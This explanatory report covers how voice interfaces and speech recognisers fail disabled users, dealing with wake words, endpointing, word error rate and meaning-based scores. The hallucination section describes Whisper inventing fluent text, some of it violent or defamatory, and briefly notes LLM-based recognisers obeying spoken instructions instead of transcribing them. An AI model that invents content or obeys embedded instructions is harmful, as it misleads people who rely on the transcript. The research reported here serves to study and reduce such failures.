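# Accessible voice interfaces: what speech technology needs besides accuracy to serve disabled and underserved users

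## How voice interfaces work and where they shut people out

A voice interface lets a person operate a device or service by speaking. Examples include Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri, the dictation button on a phone's keyboard, and the automated agent that answers when someone calls a bank. Most depend on automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns recorded speech into text, but some newer ones process the audio directly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features.

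For some people, speech is the easiest way to use a computer, or the only one. A person who cannot move their hands can turn off a light by asking, and a blind person can check the time without having to find a screen. Other people cannot use the same device because it does not recognise their speech or because they cannot hear its answer. Some people belong to both groups. Cerebral palsy, for example, can affect a person's hands and speech muscles, making a keyboard hard to use and voice control unreliable. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) describes it as a paradox that voice control fails the people who stand to gain most from it.

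### Help that nobody had planned

Voice interfaces benefited some disabled people early on. Pradhan, Mehta and Findlater (2018), in *Accessibility came by accident*, studied customer reviews of Amazon's Echo, a speaker with Alexa built in, sold to the general public. Pradhan's thesis, *Exploring the Accessibility of Home-Based, Voice-Controlled Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2018), describes how the researchers collected about 61,600 reviews, searched them for just over a hundred words connected with disability, and kept the 346 that described a disabled person using the device. Of these, 37.9% mentioned visual impairment, 30.6% motor impairment and 13.6% speech impairment, and 85.6% were positive in tone. In follow-up interviews with 16 blind and low-vision owners, one woman recalled nights when she had gone to bed with the light on because she could not turn it off until her husband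 came home.

Reviewers often praised even the speech recognition. Of 31 reviews that commented on it and involved a user with a speech impairment, 23 were at least partly favourable, and one reviewer wrote that Alexa could understand them when most humans could not. The reviews show that some people with speech impairments got on well with an early Echo, but not what share did. Relatives and friends wrote two-thirds of the 346 reviews, and a buyer whose Echo never responded may well have returned it without writing one.

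### Whose speech, and whose needs

Developers train most speech systems on fluent speech with a dominant accent, in a dominant variety of the language. *Speech AI for All*, by Wenzel, Pradhan and colleagues, calls this typical speech. Atypical speech differs from that training data because of disability, illness, deafness or age. The term implies no defect in the speaker.

Dysarthria is speech made unclear by weak or poorly controlled speech muscles, for example in cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or ALS (a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement). Alsayegh and Masood put its prevalence at about 170 people in 100,000. Stuttering is several times more common, affecting roughly 1% of the world's population according to *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, an Apple study by Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023). People who stutter may repeat sounds or words, stretch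 a sound, or have a block, which is a pause in which no speech comes out. Aphasia is difficulty producing or understanding language after brain damage. It is easy to confuse with dysarthria, but a person with aphasia may be unable to find the word "timer" even if they can pronounce words well, while a person with dysarthria knows the word and struggles to pronounce it.

Deaf speech is the spoken accent of people who are deaf or hard of hearing. *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026) points out that research has concentrated on sign-language input and largely overlooked deaf people who use their voices. Other people cannot rely on their own speech and use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), tools such as symbol boards and speech-generating devices. One Echo reviewer used a speech-generating device to talk to Alexa, but W3C's *Speech in Diverse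 Abilities and Barriers*, a guide from the body that sets web standards, warns that recognisers often fail on synthetic speech.

Blind people, older people and people with motor or cognitive disabilities may speak in a way that any recogniser can handle and still have trouble with other parts of a voice interface, such as a set-up screen or a command they have to remember. Speakers of poorly served languages and dialects may have no disability, but the recogniser can fail on their first word.

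*Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026) follows someone whom voice interfaces can both help and shut out, an Italian-speaking woman with Down syndrome, a genetic condition that affects about one birth in 1,000 and often affects speech. She had given up on a tablet because of its menus and icons. She had some 600 to 850 exchanges with Alexa in a typical month, mostly to play music, and over nine months the share of commands she had to repeat after a failure fell from about 20% to under 10%. She took her medication after all 270 spoken reminders, whereas her caregiver's prompting had worked an estimated half of the time. The study covers only one person, and the estimate for the caregiver's prompting is from memory. Senette interprets the fall in repeated commands as the woman adapting to Alexa, so part of the success came from her own effort.

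### One command, step by step

Lea and colleagues describe the chain of parts that handles a request when a user says, for example, "set a timer for ten minutes" to a smart speaker.

A voice interaction begins with the wake word, the phrase that makes a device start listening, such as "Alexa" or "OK Google". A small program on the device monitors the microphone constantly for that phrase alone. This step is fragile because the detector has to decide from a very short clip, with no surrounding sentence to help (López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues, 2026, *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*). Their own system uses 1.5 seconds. A person with dysarthria may never get past this step. In *Enhancing Voice Wake-Up for Dysarthria*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a Mandarin detector on typical speakers. In testing, it missed none of the wake words from two typical speakers but 37% of those from six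 speakers with dysarthria. Further training on other people with dysarthria cut the misses to 19%, and three minutes of recordings from each user cut them to 8%, though the detector still did badly for the person with the least intelligible speech. The training set was small, and a commercial detector might do better, but Gao and colleagues could not test one because their recordings did not contain the commercial wake words.

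The effect of age is harder to judge because López and colleagues, who found only slight differences between age groups, left the one speaker over 50 in their test set out of the comparison. Memory also matters. One Echo reviewer described an 89-year-old who had difficulty remembering the word "Alexa", and an assistant that responds only to one exact word can't help her when she forgets it.

Once awake, the smart speaker records the command until a component called the endpointer detects that the user has finished speaking. The endpointer relies largely on silence, so if a stutter causes a silent block before "ten", it can cut the request off at "set a timer for".

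In automatic speech recognition (ASR), one component matches the sound to units of speech, another estimates which word sequences are likely, and a decoder combines the two into a transcript. A stuttered timer command such as "T-t-ten minutes" can trouble both components, because the sounds fit poorly and the sequence is rare in the training data. Alsayegh and Masood ran eight commercial services on recordings of eight people with dysarthria. They measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. For mild dysarthria, the best services had error rates of only 1 to 2%, about as good as for typical speech. For severe dysarthria, the rate exceeded 51% for all eight services.

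The next component works out from the transcript that the user wants a timer and that it should run for ten minutes. It can handle many transcription errors. "Set timer ten minute" will probably still work, but if "ten" is transcribed as "two", the system sets the wrong timer with no sign of a problem. Users also have to use words the system accepts. The woman in Senette's study did not use the words "stop" and "notification" in daily life. She found substitutes that Alexa accepted for stopping music, including "basta", but checking notifications required the word "notification", and those commands failed at a high rate. A person with aphasia or a failing memory can have the same problem with every command.

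The speaker then carries out the request, which is easy for a timer once someone has set the speaker up. Of Pradhan's 16 blind and low-vision interviewees, ten had found set-up difficult and half reported problems with the speaker's phone app. A voice interface can therefore exclude blind people because its app is visual.

Last, the speaker confirms the timer aloud and rings ten minutes later. A deaf cook may miss both signals. Three Echo reviewers described users with hearing loss who had trouble making out the synthetic voice, and one wished for separate tone settings for speech. Loud output can also interfere with the next command. Senette's participant liked her music at high volume, and Alexa sometimes missed her command to stop.

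These failures compound. If the wake word works 63% of the time, as it did for Gao's speakers with the standard detector, and everything after it works 80% of the time (an illustrative figure), the first attempt succeeds about half the time. Two teams working separately on these components could each find their own success rate tolerable.

### Cascaded systems and speech-to-speech models

A cascaded voice system uses separate parts for speech recognition, language processing and speech synthesis. *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) reports that most working spoken dialogue systems are cascaded, with a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in the middle. Engineers can replace any one part, but the delays from each part add up, and the language model receives only text, without the speaker's tone or hesitation.

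A speech-to-speech model takes in and produces audio without a separate transcription step. OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the company's earlier speech-to-speech model still depended on a turn detector, in effect an endpointer, to determine when to reply. OpenAI concedes that a brief pause could trigger the detector. GPT-Live, which the company released in July 2026, has no turn detector. It is full-duplex, meaning it listens while it speaks, and it decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or stay quiet.

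This could help people who speak slowly, since a model that attends to the whole utterance can use more than silence to judge whether they have finished. But in a cascade, a developer can give users two more seconds by changing a number. GPT-Live offers developers no such setting, so users must rely on the model's judgement or ask it to wait, which OpenAI says it will do.

Little is known about whether these models recognise atypical speech better. Wenzel and colleagues found only a handful of studies of fairness in models that work directly on speech, and OpenAI's launch announcement gives no results for disabled speakers. The nearest evidence is a little old, but it is discouraging. Four of the eight services that Alsayegh and Masood tested were general-purpose language models that accept audio, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and they did no better than conventional ASR on severe dysarthria.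 GPT-4o also made an error that conventional ASR did not, switching into languages the speaker was not using. Prompting it to transcribe verbatim cut its word error rate on severe dysarthria from 60.1% to 52.9%, mostly by stopping this switching.

### Assistants, dictation tools and phone lines

A smart speaker, a dictation tool and an automated phone line may run the same recogniser and still expose the user to different risks.

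| | Assistant | Dictation tool | Automated phone line |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Wake word or button | Button | A call |
| What ends the user's turn | Endpointer or speech model | Usually the user, with a button | Endpointer or speech model |
| Where the user can check the words | On a screen, if there is one | On the screen, as they appear | Nowhere, unless the agent repeats them |
| Typical effect of a wrong word | None, or the wrong action | An error in the text | A wrong entry in someone's records |

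Lea and colleagues argue that single errors matter more in dictation than in a voice assistant, because an assistant can often work out the request from a faulty transcript, while dictated text is the finished product. Users usually correct dictated text by looking at the screen and tapping, which works poorly for people who dictate because they cannot see the screen or cannot tap.

Phone lines combine low-quality audio with no screen, and the words that matter are often numbers. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta et al., 2026) compares two cascaded agents with GPT-Live on the same recordings of a haulier haggling over freight rates. The cascaded agents got 5 to 6% of all words wrong but about 13% of the spoken amounts, while GPT-Live got 2.9% of the amounts wrong. When the haulier murmured "ok" while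 the agent was speaking, the cascaded agents recorded a deal in 5 of 30 calls, and GPT-Live in none. The speaker was one of the researchers, recorded with a headset and converted to telephone format. Because these results come from a fluent speaker in favourable conditions, a caller with dysarthria is unlikely to fare better.

Such a caller may also have no other way to reach the organisation. W3C lists phone-only contact as a barrier in itself and recommends text chat, e-mail or feedback forms. Some services also use the voice as a password, and *STEAMROLLER* (2026), a paper on recognising stuttered speech, counts exclusion from these services among the harms to people who stutter.

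### The person or the design

Accessibility, usability and inclusion differ. An interface is accessible to a disabled person if that person can complete the task with it, which is what legal duties mostly address. It is usable if they can do so without unreasonable time, effort or annoyance. Inclusion concerns how the makers worked, and whether they counted this person among the users from the start. A woman with dysarthria who needs five attempts to set a kitchen timer has a smart speaker that is accessible but barely usable. If the manufacturer later lets her record samples of her voice, the device becomes more usable, but an inclusive process would have put voices like hers in the training data before the product went on sale. By contrast, many blind people could use the Echo of 2017 well, although accessibility had not driven its design.

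Alsayegh and Masood appeal to a strict standard, universal access, under which technology must work for everyone without special adaptation or later modification. Even the three minutes of recording in Gao's experiment fall short of that standard, since typical speakers need none, but they removed most of the missed wake words. For a person with a speech disorder that makes talking tiring, a few minutes of recording once should be weighed against repeated failures every day.

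These definitions reflect a disagreement about where the problem lies. A medical view places it in the speaker. *Cripping AI* (2026) describes how this view shapes speech technology: clinicians measure stuttering by counting and timing its events, and modellers reuse the same categories as training labels, although stuttering changes with the listener, the purpose and the setting. In Lea and colleagues' survey of 61 people who stutter, 40 said their speech varied from day to day. In *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) object more broadly to treating normal variation in speech as pathology.

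Companies still need clinical measures to know whom to test. Lea and colleagues had a speech-language pathologist grade each survey participant's stutter, and found that speech systems worked reasonably well for some people with mild patterns and much worse for those with moderate or severe ones. But these grades are a poor guide to what needs fixing. Senette's participant could stop her music with "basta" but failed to reach her notifications, though her speech and vocabulary were the same both times. The difference was the number of words that Amazon's designers had allowed for each function.

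No recogniser that Alsayegh and Masood tested could cope with severe dysarthria, but designers can decide whether speech is the only way to use an interface. Lea and colleagues note that people can already type requests to Siri or Alexa, which skips speech recognition altogether.

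## What word error rate measures and what it misses

Developers usually compare speech recognisers by word error rate (WER), the measure behind Alsayegh and Masood's results for dysarthria. To calculate it, a program lines up the recogniser's output with a reference transcript, usually one that a person has checked, and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. A change can be a substitution (S), where the output has the wrong word, an insertion (I), where it has an extra word, or a deletion (D), where a word is missing. With N standing for the number of words in the reference, the formula is:

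WER = (S + I + D) / N

Suppose someone says "turn off the heating at nine", which is six words. One recogniser outputs "turn on the heating at nine". It has made one substitution, so its WER is 1/6, or about 17%, but the heating comes on at nine. Another outputs "um turn off heating at nine please". It has inserted two words and deleted one, so its WER is 3/6, or 50%, but the system can still do what the user wanted. A developer who chose between them by WER would pick the one that reverses the command.

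WER can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of words while the number of words in the reference transcript stays fixed. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2025) gives the example of a speaker with dysarthria who said "open Duolingo" (a language-learning app). The recogniser output "open gulamnba", a WER of 50%. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to correct this, it returned seven words, and the WER rose to 300%. In another example, a recogniser spelled out a speaker's repeated sounds and reached 256%, equivalent to 23 errors in a nine-word sentence, although a reader could still follow the output. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to recognise the speech of disabled people, which capped WER at 100% for each utterance so that such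 cases would not distort the average.

How researchers average error rates also matters, especially for short commands. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested six commercial services on interviews with people with aphasia and with a comparison group. Their main figures are pooled, dividing total errors by total words. When they averaged each recording's rate instead, WER was four to nine points higher, which suggests that short recordings had higher error rates. A pooled figure may therefore understate the error rate of a recogniser that people will mostly use for commands of five or six words.

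### Two correct transcripts of the same recording

If a person who stutters says "I I want to uhmm go", the verbatim transcript keeps all six words, and the intended transcript is "I want to go". Both are correct. A recogniser that outputs "I want to go" has a WER of 0% against the intended transcript but 33% against the verbatim one, because it leaves out two of the six words. One that outputs all six words has a WER of 0% against the verbatim transcript but 50% against the intended one, because it adds two words to the four.

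Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, measured how much the choice of reference transcript affects comparisons between models. They ran 11 openly available models, without further training, on 3,430 samples from FluencyBank's recorded English interviews with people who stutter, and scored each output against both transcripts. The same six models did best on both, but in a different order.

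| Model | Type | WER, intended transcript (rank) | WER, verbatim transcript (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | Autoregressive | 13.9% (1) | 22.0% (2) |
| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | Autoregressive | 16.1% (2) | 25.0% (3) |
| NVIDIA Transducer | Autoregressive | 23.8% (3) | 28.3% (6) |
| NVIDIA FastConformer | CTC | 25.6% (4) | 25.5% (4) |
| NVIDIA CTC | CTC | 27.4% (5) | 17.2% (1) |
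| NVIDIA QuartzNet | CTC | 30.8% (6) | 28.1% (5) |

Toyin and colleagues attribute the difference to how each type of model turns sound into words. An autoregressive model produces text one piece at a time, basing each choice on both the recording and the text so far. After "I", a second "I" is an unlikely next word, so the model tends to drop the repetition and go on to "want". A model trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) labels each short stretch of sound largely independently of the other labels, so the repetition is more likely to appear in the transcript.

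This tendency has exceptions. FastConformer, a CTC model, did equally well on both references. SpeechBrain's Transformer, an autoregressive model outside the top six, did worse on the intended transcript (73%) than on the verbatim one (62%), though it was close to unusable on either. Toyin and colleagues argue that training data cannot explain the whole pattern, because NVIDIA's models were trained on the same collection of speech. That is doubtful for Canary, because Canary-1B-v2 was trained on transcripts that Whisper had produced, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), and may have picked up some of Whisper's tendency to tidy transcripts. The Transducer and CTC models make a cleaner comparison, and they differ in the expected direction.

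Even the best model for transcribing what speakers meant to say often garbled a repetition instead of removing it. When one person repeated parts of "I had therapy", Canary produced "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." Another person repeated the start of "bureaucratic" in "just kind of bureaucratic stuff", which became "just kind of your bureaucratic self". Stretched sounds caused the fewest errors, while repetitions of part of a syllable or of several syllables together were the hardest.

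The transcript a person wants depends on the setting. Toyin and colleagues expect someone who stutters to want the intended transcript when dictating an article, and a voice assistant also needs it to carry out a command. A speech therapist would want the verbatim one, to see which sounds bring on a stutter. Preferences for captions are less predictable. *Cripping AI* draws on work by AImpower.org, a non-profit that works with people who stutter, including its studies of video meetings and voice commands. Captioning systems often delete stuttered speech by default, but many people who stutter want the option of verbatim captions, because they want colleagues to regard stuttering as normal and do not want software to hide part of their identity. Some cared more about making other people aware of stuttering than about having every stutter marked correctly. For them, a caption with a WER of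 zero against the intended transcript would have left out the stuttering they wanted shown.

Mei and colleagues showed six members of a Boston University aphasia group several versions of one sentence, from a full transcript with every "um", broken-off word and repetition to "He wanted to, they were having a ball". All six preferred the shortest version and said it came closest to what they meant. Some also thought less tidy transcripts could be useful in speech therapy as a record of progress. The participants wanted to be able to choose between versions. Six people can't represent everyone with aphasia.

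The amount of cleaning also changed which service did better. On speakers with aphasia, Whisper did better than Amazon's service when the researchers cleaned the transcripts lightly, but worse when they cleaned them as thoroughly as the six participants preferred. Both differences were statistically significant. The transcripts date from October 2023, so the ranking is out of date, but a company could still pick the cleaning method that favours its own product.

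Zheng and colleagues scored every utterance against both transcripts and kept the lower WER, which avoided choosing a reference. For the Whisper model that served as their baseline, the choice made a difference in about 15% of utterances. Their method is fair to developers, who may have built their systems for different purposes, but it is less useful to a buyer. A dictation program that printed every repetition would not be penalized, though its users would have to delete the repetitions by hand.

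### Scores that try to measure meaning

Because WER counts "on" for "off" as a smaller error than a harmless "um" and "please", researchers have built scores that compare meanings. BERTScore, which other scores build on, uses a language model to turn each word, in its context, into a list of numbers, then matches words in the transcript with the most similar words in the reference. A score near 1 is meant to indicate nearly the same meaning. But opposites often occur in similar contexts and so get similar numbers. Phukon and colleagues found that BERTScore gave 0.87 to "The project deadline is flexible" when the speaker had said "not flexible".

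Scores for single words can be even further off. *SeMaScore* (Sasindran, Yelchuri and Prabhakar, 2024) reports a BERTScore of 0.98 when "smoking" is transcribed as "something". The paper's own measure, also called SeMaScore, first aligns the transcript with the reference letter by letter, so that "havea" matches "have a" and "sand wich" matches "sandwich". It multiplies each matched segment's similarity in meaning by the proportion of letters that agree, then averages the segments, giving more weight to those that contribute more to the meaning of the sentence. It gives "something" for "smoking" a score of 0.3.

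But spelling then becomes a problem. Toyin and colleagues scored several short phrases from people who stutter, and the results show how unreliable each measure is at this length.

| Intended phrase | Output | WER | SeMaScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twenty percent environmental | 20 percent environmental | 33% | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| you're a bully | you're bullied | 50% | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| you're a bully | your your bullet | 100% | 0.37 | 0.84 |
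| to callier center | to calgary center | 33% | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| to callier center | to cali or centers | 100% | 0.64 | 0.86 |

SeMaScore gives almost the same score to "20 percent", which is correct, and "you're bullied", which turns the bully into the victim. BERTScore handles the number well but gives "your your bullet" 0.84. Converting all numbers to one format before scoring would fix the problem with "20", but it would not help when a system transcribes "turn off the heating at nine" as "turn on the heating at nine". If all six words carried equal weight, SeMaScore would be close to 0.9 for this reversed command, because five words match perfectly and "on" shares a letter with "off".

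SemScore, which Phukon and colleagues designed for dysarthric speech, combines three measures:

SemScore = 0.40 × entailment + 0.28 × BERTScore + 0.32 × similarity of sound

Entailment is a language model's estimate of the probability that the transcript and the reference each imply the other, so it should catch the contradiction between "flexible" and "not flexible". Similarity of sound is included because a reader can often guess the right word from one that sounds like it. To set the weights, the researchers had six people rate 100 pairs of transcripts from 1 to 5 for how well the output preserved the meaning, and fitted the formula to the ratings. The formula's scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the ratings. The raters' correlations with one another ranged from 0.78 to 0.93, so the formula agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

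In one example from the Speech Accessibility Project Challenge, a speaker asked "how do you spell exercise". One system transcribed this as "how do you feel exercise", with a WER of 20% and a SemScore of 42%. Another transcribed it as "how to spell exercise", with a WER of 40% and a SemScore of 90%. SemScore works well on this short request because it is higher for the transcript that an assistant could answer.

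But the weights also limit how much a contradiction can lower the score. Suppose a reversed heating command gets zero for entailment, the same 0.87 from BERTScore as the deadline example, and 0.95 for similarity of sound because nearly every word is correct. The total is 0.28 × 0.87 + 0.32 × 0.95, or about 0.55, so a transcript that tells the heating to do the opposite still gets more than half marks. The formula also reflects how people rated transcripts they read. A person reading "open gulamnba" may work out which app the speaker meant, but a phone has to match the words to an app it has installed.

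Another approach is to ask a language model whether a transcript preserves the meaning of what was said. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), a model's yes-or-no judgements had a correlation above 0.8 with the average human judgement on three datasets, slightly better than those of five experts. This method uses no fixed weights, so it can fail a transcript for one wrong word. However, it evaluates only the text and doesn't account for what the device will do with it.

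For commands, it makes more sense to check whether the system understood the request and its details. Sasindran and colleagues did this with 500 synthetic recordings of accented speech. They made three sets of transcripts, each with a WER of 27%. One had the recogniser's real errors, one had harmless errors such as extra articles, and one had important words removed or replaced. Software that classifies requests was right 91% of the time on the harmless set and 81% on the damaged one. The error rate for names and similar details was 21% on the harmless set, 49% on the recogniser's own transcripts and 59% on the damaged set. The recogniser's real errors were therefore nearly as bad for such details as the deliberate ones, but neither its WER nor its BERTScore of 0.94 showed this. Meaning-based scores look more useful for judging a single utterance than for ranking whole systems, where Zheng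 and colleagues found that SemScore and WER almost always agreed.

### Text that nobody spoke

Recognisers sometimes hallucinate, outputting whole phrases that have no basis in the recording. WER counts these words as insertions, the same as a repeated "the", but they do a different kind of harm. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Careless Whisper* that a reader who sees "orchestra violence" can work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins". A fluent invented sentence gives the reader no such clue.

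Their study used Whisper, OpenAI's 2022 speech recogniser, through the company's online service. They ran it in April 2023 and again in May on 13,140 short segments from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people who have aphasia and a comparison group. They looked for segments where the two runs differed by several words and the output was longer than the reference transcript, and checked these by hand. About 1.4% of transcripts contained invented text. When one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", one of the two transcripts added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter". Other transcripts included an invented weapon, relative or website. The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful because they described violence, made false claims about people or imitated an authority such as a broadcaster. The true rate of invention was probably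 higher, since their method would miss any invented text that was identical in both runs.

Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the comparison group. Much of the difference probably comes from pauses. On average, 41% of the length of recordings of people with aphasia contained no voice, against 15% for the comparison group. In a statistical model that accounted for pauses and word count, longer pauses were still associated with more invented text, and the effect of aphasia was not statistically significant at the 5% level. If pauses are responsible, anyone who speaks with long silences is at risk, whatever the reason for them.

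The problem shrank within months. In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments that had produced inventions, and only 12 did so again, nine of them from people with aphasia. Chance cannot explain a fall this large, because those segments had failed in 312 of 374 earlier transcripts. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI invented nothing on the same segments. That comparison favours Whisper's competitors, because the researchers had picked segments where Whisper failed and would have missed any where only another service did. Mei and colleagues, who include the same researchers, later checked all six services on longer stretches of AphasiaBank speech and again found inventions only from Whisper. They confirmed 56, 53 of them from speakers with aphasia.

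Zolkepli traces the problem to Whisper's decoder, which is in effect a language model guided by the sound. When the sound carries little information, the decoder produces likely text instead, and its training gave it little practice at producing nothing. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that WER also fails on silence, because the correct transcript is empty and the formula would divide by N, which is zero. Researchers have to count separately how often a recogniser produces any words during silence.

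By that count, older versions of Whisper remain poor. When Zolkepli played 42 clips of room noise to Whisper large-v3, released in 2023, it produced words for 62% of them. People still download the model about 4.6 million times a month, according to Zolkepli, eight times as often as its nearest open rival. Commercial models have improved. In *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, a test on dentists' dictation, an earlier Whisper model invented text in 57 of 200 transcripts, while OpenAI's newer GPT-4o Transcribe did so in none. OpenAI says that a transcription model from December 2025 hallucinates 89% less than its original Whisper service, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API*. OpenAI's July 2026 guide, *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe*, covers still newer models. None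 of these results come from speakers with long pauses, so they do not show that the gap between people with and without aphasia has closed.

The best evidence on the original recordings comes from *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a version of Whisper retrained to produce verbatim transcripts. It produced no harmful made-up text on the AphasiaBank segments that Koenecke and colleagues identified. On ten of them its output repeated in a loop, which its developers fixed by deleting any word timed at less than a twentieth of a second.

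Training a speech model on noise and music with empty transcripts can reduce invented text, but it can also make the model miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper trained this way. It produced words on only 17% of the room-noise clips, but it recognised only 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the standard model, and output nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech. Those clips were artificial, and nobody in the study stuttered. Even so, a model that drops repeated speech is a bad choice for people who repeat words involuntarily. Zolkepli got a better result by adding synthetic recordings of phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", so that the model learned to output them only when someone said them. The best version produced words on 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recognised 83% of the spoken phrases, but it still produced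 words on 48% of real recordings without a voice.

Newer recognisers that contain a general-purpose language model can fail in other ways. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists unrequested translation, needless repetition, the loss of long passages, and following a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it. How a model fails depends on its design. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that with 30% of the audio blanked out, 86% of the words that a small Whisper model added were loops of the same phrase. Qwen3, a newer model, hardly looped, while Granite-Speech, which compresses the audio more heavily before passing it to its language model, looped about half the time.

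Software cannot yet reliably detect hallucinations in finished transcripts. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) tested how well language models flag hallucinated transcripts, using F1, which combines how many hallucinations a detector finds with how often its flags are right. The best model scored 59% when it could see the correct transcript and 33% when it could not. A hospital or phone company has no correct transcript to compare with, so for now its detector would miss many hallucinations or raise many false alarms.

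### The perfect transcriber

Voice interfaces might not be accessible even if the recogniser made no errors, produced whichever transcript the user preferred, invented no text, and worked for every voice.

1. A voice system completes a task only if every step works, from the wake word to a reply that the user can perceive.
2. WER measures one of these steps, the match between the transcript and the speech in the recording.
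3. The transcription step can therefore be perfect while another step fails.
4. Disabled people often meet barriers at the other steps. A person with aphasia may not find the word "timer", a deaf person may not hear the reply, and a person who uses a symbol board may not speak at all.
5. A voice system with a perfect transcriber can therefore still be inaccessible.

When Mei and colleagues first tested Microsoft's service, the default version stopped transcribing during the long pauses that are common in aphasia. They switched to a continuous version, which was sensible for comparing transcripts, but their published error rate for Microsoft therefore leaves out this failure. A customer with aphasia whose bank had kept the default version would have had this problem on every call with a long pause.

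If the reference transcript contains everything the person said, WER counts words missed at the end of a sentence as deletions, so a transcriber that misses them isn't perfect. A test on complete, live requests would therefore find more problems than the usual test on finished recordings. Accuracy would still not be enough, because even perfect transcription doesn't let someone who cannot speak make a request, or someone who cannot hear listen to the answer.

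The more serious reply accepts the argument but disputes its importance. It holds that most failures users report begin with misrecognition, so better accuracy would remove most of the problem, and designers should not spend scarce effort on the rest. Recent results give this view some support. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) write that the accuracy gap makes voice interfaces effectively unusable for millions of people. Of the 25 systems they compared on recordings of people with dysarthria, the best had a WER of 13.4%. The Decoder reports that the leading systems have rates of 2.3 to 3% on a general benchmark. The recordings differ, so the comparison is only approximate. If errors fell on words at random, a six-word command would contain at least one error 58% of the time at a WER of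 13.4%, and 13% of the time at 2.3%. Real errors cluster, so both percentages are too high, but the difference is large enough to decide whether someone keeps using a device.

Accuracy is also improving quickly. Moure and colleagues cut the WER of one model from 13.9% to 6.6% by training it further on speech from other people with dysarthria. The winner of the Speech Accessibility Project Challenge reached 8.1%, compared with 17.8% for the Whisper baseline. Better recognition would reduce the need for repeated commands and corrections.

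Moure and colleagues measured transcripts but did not ask users which failures stopped them, so they have no count of those failures. Mei and colleagues' study offers weak evidence that people can find speech recognition usable despite its errors. Five of seven people with aphasia said that it worked moderately well for them and one said very well, although the services made six to ten more errors per hundred words for speakers with aphasia than for the comparison group. These seven belonged to a group that discusses technology, and most of them used speech recognition often, so the sample probably left out people for whom it worked badly.

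Recognition accuracy is probably the main barrier for a person with severe dysarthria, because a system that gets half the words wrong fails before other features can matter. It cannot be the main barrier for deaf users who type or sign, or for people who do not speak. For many people in between, complaints would be a poor guide to the cause. Someone whom the endpointer cuts off in the middle of a block hears the same "sorry, I didn't catch that" as someone whose words the recogniser mistook, and both will say that the device didn't understand them. *Cripping AI* suggests that, among people who stutter, repetitions are more likely to lead to invented captions and blocks are more likely to lead to cut-offs. A more accurate recogniser would help with the captions, but preventing cut-offs requires a system that waits longer before treating a pause as the end of speech.

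## Enough time to speak and to listen

A voice system has to decide which pause means that the user has finished. According to *Developing Conversational Speech Systems for Robots to Detect Speech Biomarkers of Cognition* (2025), people often start to reply within 200 milliseconds of the other person's last word, although putting together a full reply should take at least 600. They must therefore be predicting when the sentence will end. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) lists cues that can help, including whether the sentence sounds complete, its intonation and loudness, a drawn-out final syllable, and where the speaker is looking.

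The simplest endpointers ignore most of these cues. A voice activity detector labels each moment of sound as speech or silence, and when a silence reaches a set limit, the system treats the turn as over. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) reports that the most widely used voice agents still worked this way in 2025. The limit can be short. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of seven voice systems, used a limit of half a second for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and Google's Gemini Live.

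Suppose a woman with Parkinson's disease pauses three times in a typical request, and each pause has a 10% chance of outlasting the system's limit on silence. Her chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, so the system cuts her off 27% of the time. If she pauses six times, perhaps because she is giving an address, it cuts her off 47% of the time. A longer limit that reduced the risk to 2% per pause would cut off 6% of her three-pause requests. But the system cannot distinguish the end of a request from a pause until the limit has passed, so a longer limit delays every reply, including replies to people who never pause.

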